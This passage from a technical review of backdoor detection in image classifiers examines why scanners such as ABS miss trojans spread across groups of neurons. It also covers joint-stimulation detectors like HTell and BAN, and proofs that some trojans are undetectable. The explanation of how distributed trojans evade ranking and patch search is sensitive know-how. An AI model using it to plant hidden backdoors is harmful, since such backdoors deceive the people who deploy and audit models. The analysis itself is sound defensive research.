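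The theorem has other limits. It covers only two labels and the weights of the last layer. It also treats the features as fixed, whereas training a real network changes the earlier layers that produce them. Ordinary data poisoning doesn't prepare the model for the most harmful small changes either. ABS also scans inner layers, where the trojan may look different. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026), which describes a way to correct pictures while a model is in use, cites an analysis in which clean and poisoned pictures can differ most in an earlier layer. The theorem's conclusion is about a small set of features, while ABS needs a single neuron, so the theorem better fits the SRI detector, which excites the suspected neurons together.

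### Evidence that trojans spread

*Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) objects that a trigger's effect may be spread over many neurons, each contributing only a small part. The paper presents this as a possibility, not a measured result.

Qiu and colleagues came closer to testing whether one neuron is enough when they reran ABS. It could detect their trojaned models when 50 per cent of the training data was poisoned, but at 11 and 1.5 per cent the models' REASR was close to that of clean models. They suggest that heavy poisoning changes a few neurons drastically, whereas lighter poisoning spreads the trojan across the network.

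The SRI detector also does better when the attacker poisons more of the data. On models from the second TrojAI round, Sikka and colleagues report an ROC-AUC of 0.78 when at least 29 per cent of the data was poisoned and 0.62 when the share was lower.

In a second test, Qiu and colleagues used 50 per cent poisoning but kept each trojaned model's weights close to those of a clean model. The trigger still worked on more than 99 per cent of pictures. Across four pairs of models, the trojaned model's REASR differed from the clean model's by at most 1.6 percentage points, and the clean model scored higher in two pairs. They conclude that the one-neuron assumption rarely holds in practice.

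That conclusion goes beyond their evidence, because they never measured how many neurons carried the trojan. REASR would also be low if the compromised neuron ranked below tenth or was in a layer the scan skipped, or if the search for a patch failed. Their results also conflict with the high REASR values in the ABS paper. That paper gives only one score for each set of three poisoning rates, and Qiu and colleagues say this score matches their results only if it is the best of the three.

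Researchers who have planted a trojan and know its trigger could fairly easily test directly how many neurons it depends on. They could record a layer's activations on a picture with the trigger and copy them into a clean picture's activations, first for one neuron, then for two, and so on. The smallest number that changes the label on most pictures would show whether the trojan depends on one neuron or many. Pruning gives only a rough upper estimate of this number. For example, the 233 neurons that Wu and Wang removed to disable a Blend trojan may have included many that had nothing to do with it.

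### Where the scan fails

On the group-only trojan, ABS probably fails at the ranking step. Each of the ten neurons has an NSF that rises linearly by 0.4 points per unit of activation. If the scan samples activations up to 3, each neuron has a lift of only 1.2. A clean neuron that responds to antlers might have a lift of 6, and a few such neurons are enough to fill the ten candidate places. ABS would then never try to build a trigger from any neuron that carries the trojan.

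Raising the limit on activations doesn't solve this. With a limit of 25, each trojan neuron would have a lift of 10 and could force the target label by itself. But a clean neuron with a weight of 0.5 would have a lift of 12.5 and would still rank higher.

Even if one of the ten neurons became a candidate, the search for a patch might miss the trigger. The loss rewards activation in the candidate and penalises activation in the rest of the layer. The real trigger raises the candidate by 3 and the other nine neurons by a total of 27. If the two terms have equal weight, the trigger adds 27 − 3 = 24 to the loss, so it scores worse than an unchanged picture. A patch that raised only the candidate, also by 3, would lower the loss by 3, but it would add just 1.2 points to the target logit and leave the label unchanged.

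This second failure is less certain. With equal weights, the loss would also penalise the real trigger of a redundant trojan if the trojan's neurons were all in one layer. But ABS found triggers in models with several compromised neurons, so either those neurons were in different layers or the penalty had little effect. The TrojAI version of ABS, with its extra logit term, would also reward the real trigger for all 12 points if the ranking had identified the right label.

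### Searching for groups

According to Liu and colleagues, stimulating several neurons together requires little change to the program but greatly enlarges the search. A layer of 512 neurons contains 130,816 pairs and 22,238,720 triples. A scanner that uses ten pictures and five activation levels, and always raises all the neurons in a group by the same amount, needs 25,600 partial runs of the network for single neurons, 6.5 million for pairs and 1.1 billion for triples.

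None of these searches would reveal the group-only trojan in the example, because a pair adds only 2.4 points and a triple adds only 3.6. The scanner would have to test groups of nine, and there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ such groups among 512 neurons.

When the neurons' contributions are additive, the scanner doesn't need an exhaustive search. It can rank the neurons by how much each one raises a label, then stimulate the top ten or twenty together. This shortcut fails for neurons such as *a* and *b* in the earlier example, which have no effect separately and would rank at the bottom. Liu and colleagues leave identifying such interacting neurons to future work.

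Larger groups also make a positive result less informative. A single neuron that can force a label on every picture while staying within its normal activation range is suspicious. Setting all 512 neurons in a layer can force a label even in a clean model, because copying the layer's activations from a picture of an airplane will make any accurate model return "airplane". A group of twenty neurons may do the same by representing wings, engines and sky. A scanner that stimulates groups therefore has to be calibrated against the group size normally needed to force a label in a clean model.

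### How ABS handled less conspicuous neurons

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on models that they had trained to avoid conspicuous neurons. They trained three network designs on CIFAR-10, using three versions of a penalty for unusual activations. They increased the penalty until accuracy on clean pictures had dropped by more than 3 percentage points or, in some cases, until there was almost nothing left to penalise. The trigger worked on every test picture in all of these models. ABS found all the trojans when it built triggers from the 40 highest-ranked neurons instead of the usual ten.

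The penalty had evidently made the compromised neurons less prominent without removing them. ABS still found each trojan through a single neuron, so none of these trojans could be found only through a group of neurons. The test shows that ABS can tolerate a somewhat lower ranking, but even 40 candidates would not have been enough for the TrojAI model whose compromised neuron ranked 134th.

Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the trojans ABS would have found with ten candidates, or how many clean models it would have flagged with 40. If each candidate in a clean model had an independent 2 per cent chance of producing an effective patch, ABS would falsely flag 18 per cent of clean models with ten candidates and 55 per cent with 40. The real increase in false alarms may be smaller, since lower-ranked neurons are probably less likely to produce such patches. Reconstruction would also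 take four times as long with 40 candidates.

Liu and colleagues also tried building a trigger from several neurons at once. For 15 Network in Network models with patch triggers, they changed the loss to reward the summed activation of all the compromised neurons in a model. The resulting triggers looked no better than those built from one neuron, and both kinds had a very high REASR. They take this as support for using one neuron.

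However, the experiment combined only neurons that ABS had already found one at a time, so it tested redundant trojans. If a trojan worked only through a group of neurons, ABS would have found no individual neurons to combine.

*Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that ABS caught a trojan when it relied on a simple colour shift, but not once it stopped relying on one. ABS may have failed because the remaining neurons mostly worked in combination or because the trigger was too complex for it to reconstruct.

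### Stimulating many neurons at once

Several detectors, including FeatureRE, avoid choosing a single neuron. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) describes HTell, which replaces all the activations in a layer with random numbers and runs the rest of the network on them. To choose the range of these numbers, HTell first passes images of random noise through the earlier layers and records the activations, so it needs no real images.

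Random activations can expose neurons that have an effect only in combination. If *a* and *b* each take a random value between 0 and 8, their sum exceeds 10 in 28 per cent of draws, which activates the neuron above them. In the group-only example, random values with an average of 3 would add an average of 12 points to the target logit.

The layer's other 502 neurons also respond, which makes the result harder to interpret. If their weights to each label have magnitude 0.1 and random signs, their combined effect would typically shift a label's average logit by about 7 points up or down. More random draws wouldn't remove this shift, because the weights stay the same. The trojan's 12 points would probably still be noticeable, but a weaker trojan could be indistinguishable from the ordinary differences between labels. Images of random noise may also produce lower activations than the trigger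 does, in which case the scan would not reach the range where the trojan works.

BAN uses an optimiser instead of random numbers. The gradient shows how every neuron affects the loss, so a single step can adjust all ten neurons in the group-only example without a list of possible groups. Xu and colleagues tested BAN on traffic-sign models with four types of attack. BAN detected all 20 trojaned models of each type, while Neural Cleanse detected 20, 8, 0 and 13 for the four types. Xu and colleagues give no results for clean traffic-sign models, so this test doesn't measure false alarms.

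The results for BAN show that a detector can work without assuming that a single neuron carries the trojan, but they don't show that it can find trojans that ABS would miss because of that assumption. Xu and colleagues did not measure how many neurons carried each trojan. Perturbing neurons jointly also disturbs the ordinary ones, so BAN needs its second step.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) addresses this problem of ordinary features. A detector's score for the target label reflects both the trigger and the label's ordinary features, while other labels' scores reflect only ordinary features. For example, if the trigger contributes 5 points and the target label's ordinary features contribute 14, the target label scores 19, but another label with very distinctive features might score 20 without any trojan. The paper proposes suppressing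 the ordinary features during the search, which would ideally leave 5 points for the target label and almost none for the other.

This could help detect a weak trojan spread over many neurons and reduce false alarms from features such as antlers. It would help less if the trigger used the same features as the target label, like the red polygon that EX-RAY dismissed.

A trojan may also be spread over several layers. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, recommends combining evidence from many layers for such attacks, because inspecting a single layer or a few localised activations is not enough. Many attacks are still easier to counter. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (January 2025) reports that defences based on a model's weights could easily weaken the stealthiest attacks then available.

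### Trojans that no efficient scanner can find

Some theoretical results apply to every scanner, whether it stimulates one neuron or all of them. Choudhary and colleagues prove undetectability on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can find a certain kind of faint, sparse pattern in random noise, and they recommend developing repairs that don't require detecting the trojan first. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues argue that every trained network already contains directions that an attacker could use as a backdoor, and they conjecture that trojans based on these directions are also undetectable.

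The existing proof that trojans can be undetectable in modern image classifiers compares trojaned models with clean ones whose weights contain added random noise. A scanner might still be able to tell the trojaned models from ordinary trained models without this noise, but if it relied on that difference, it would also flag clean models with noisy weights. The proof also covers only trojans that an attacker builds in a particular way, so it doesn't imply that trojans from ordinary data poisoning are undetectable.
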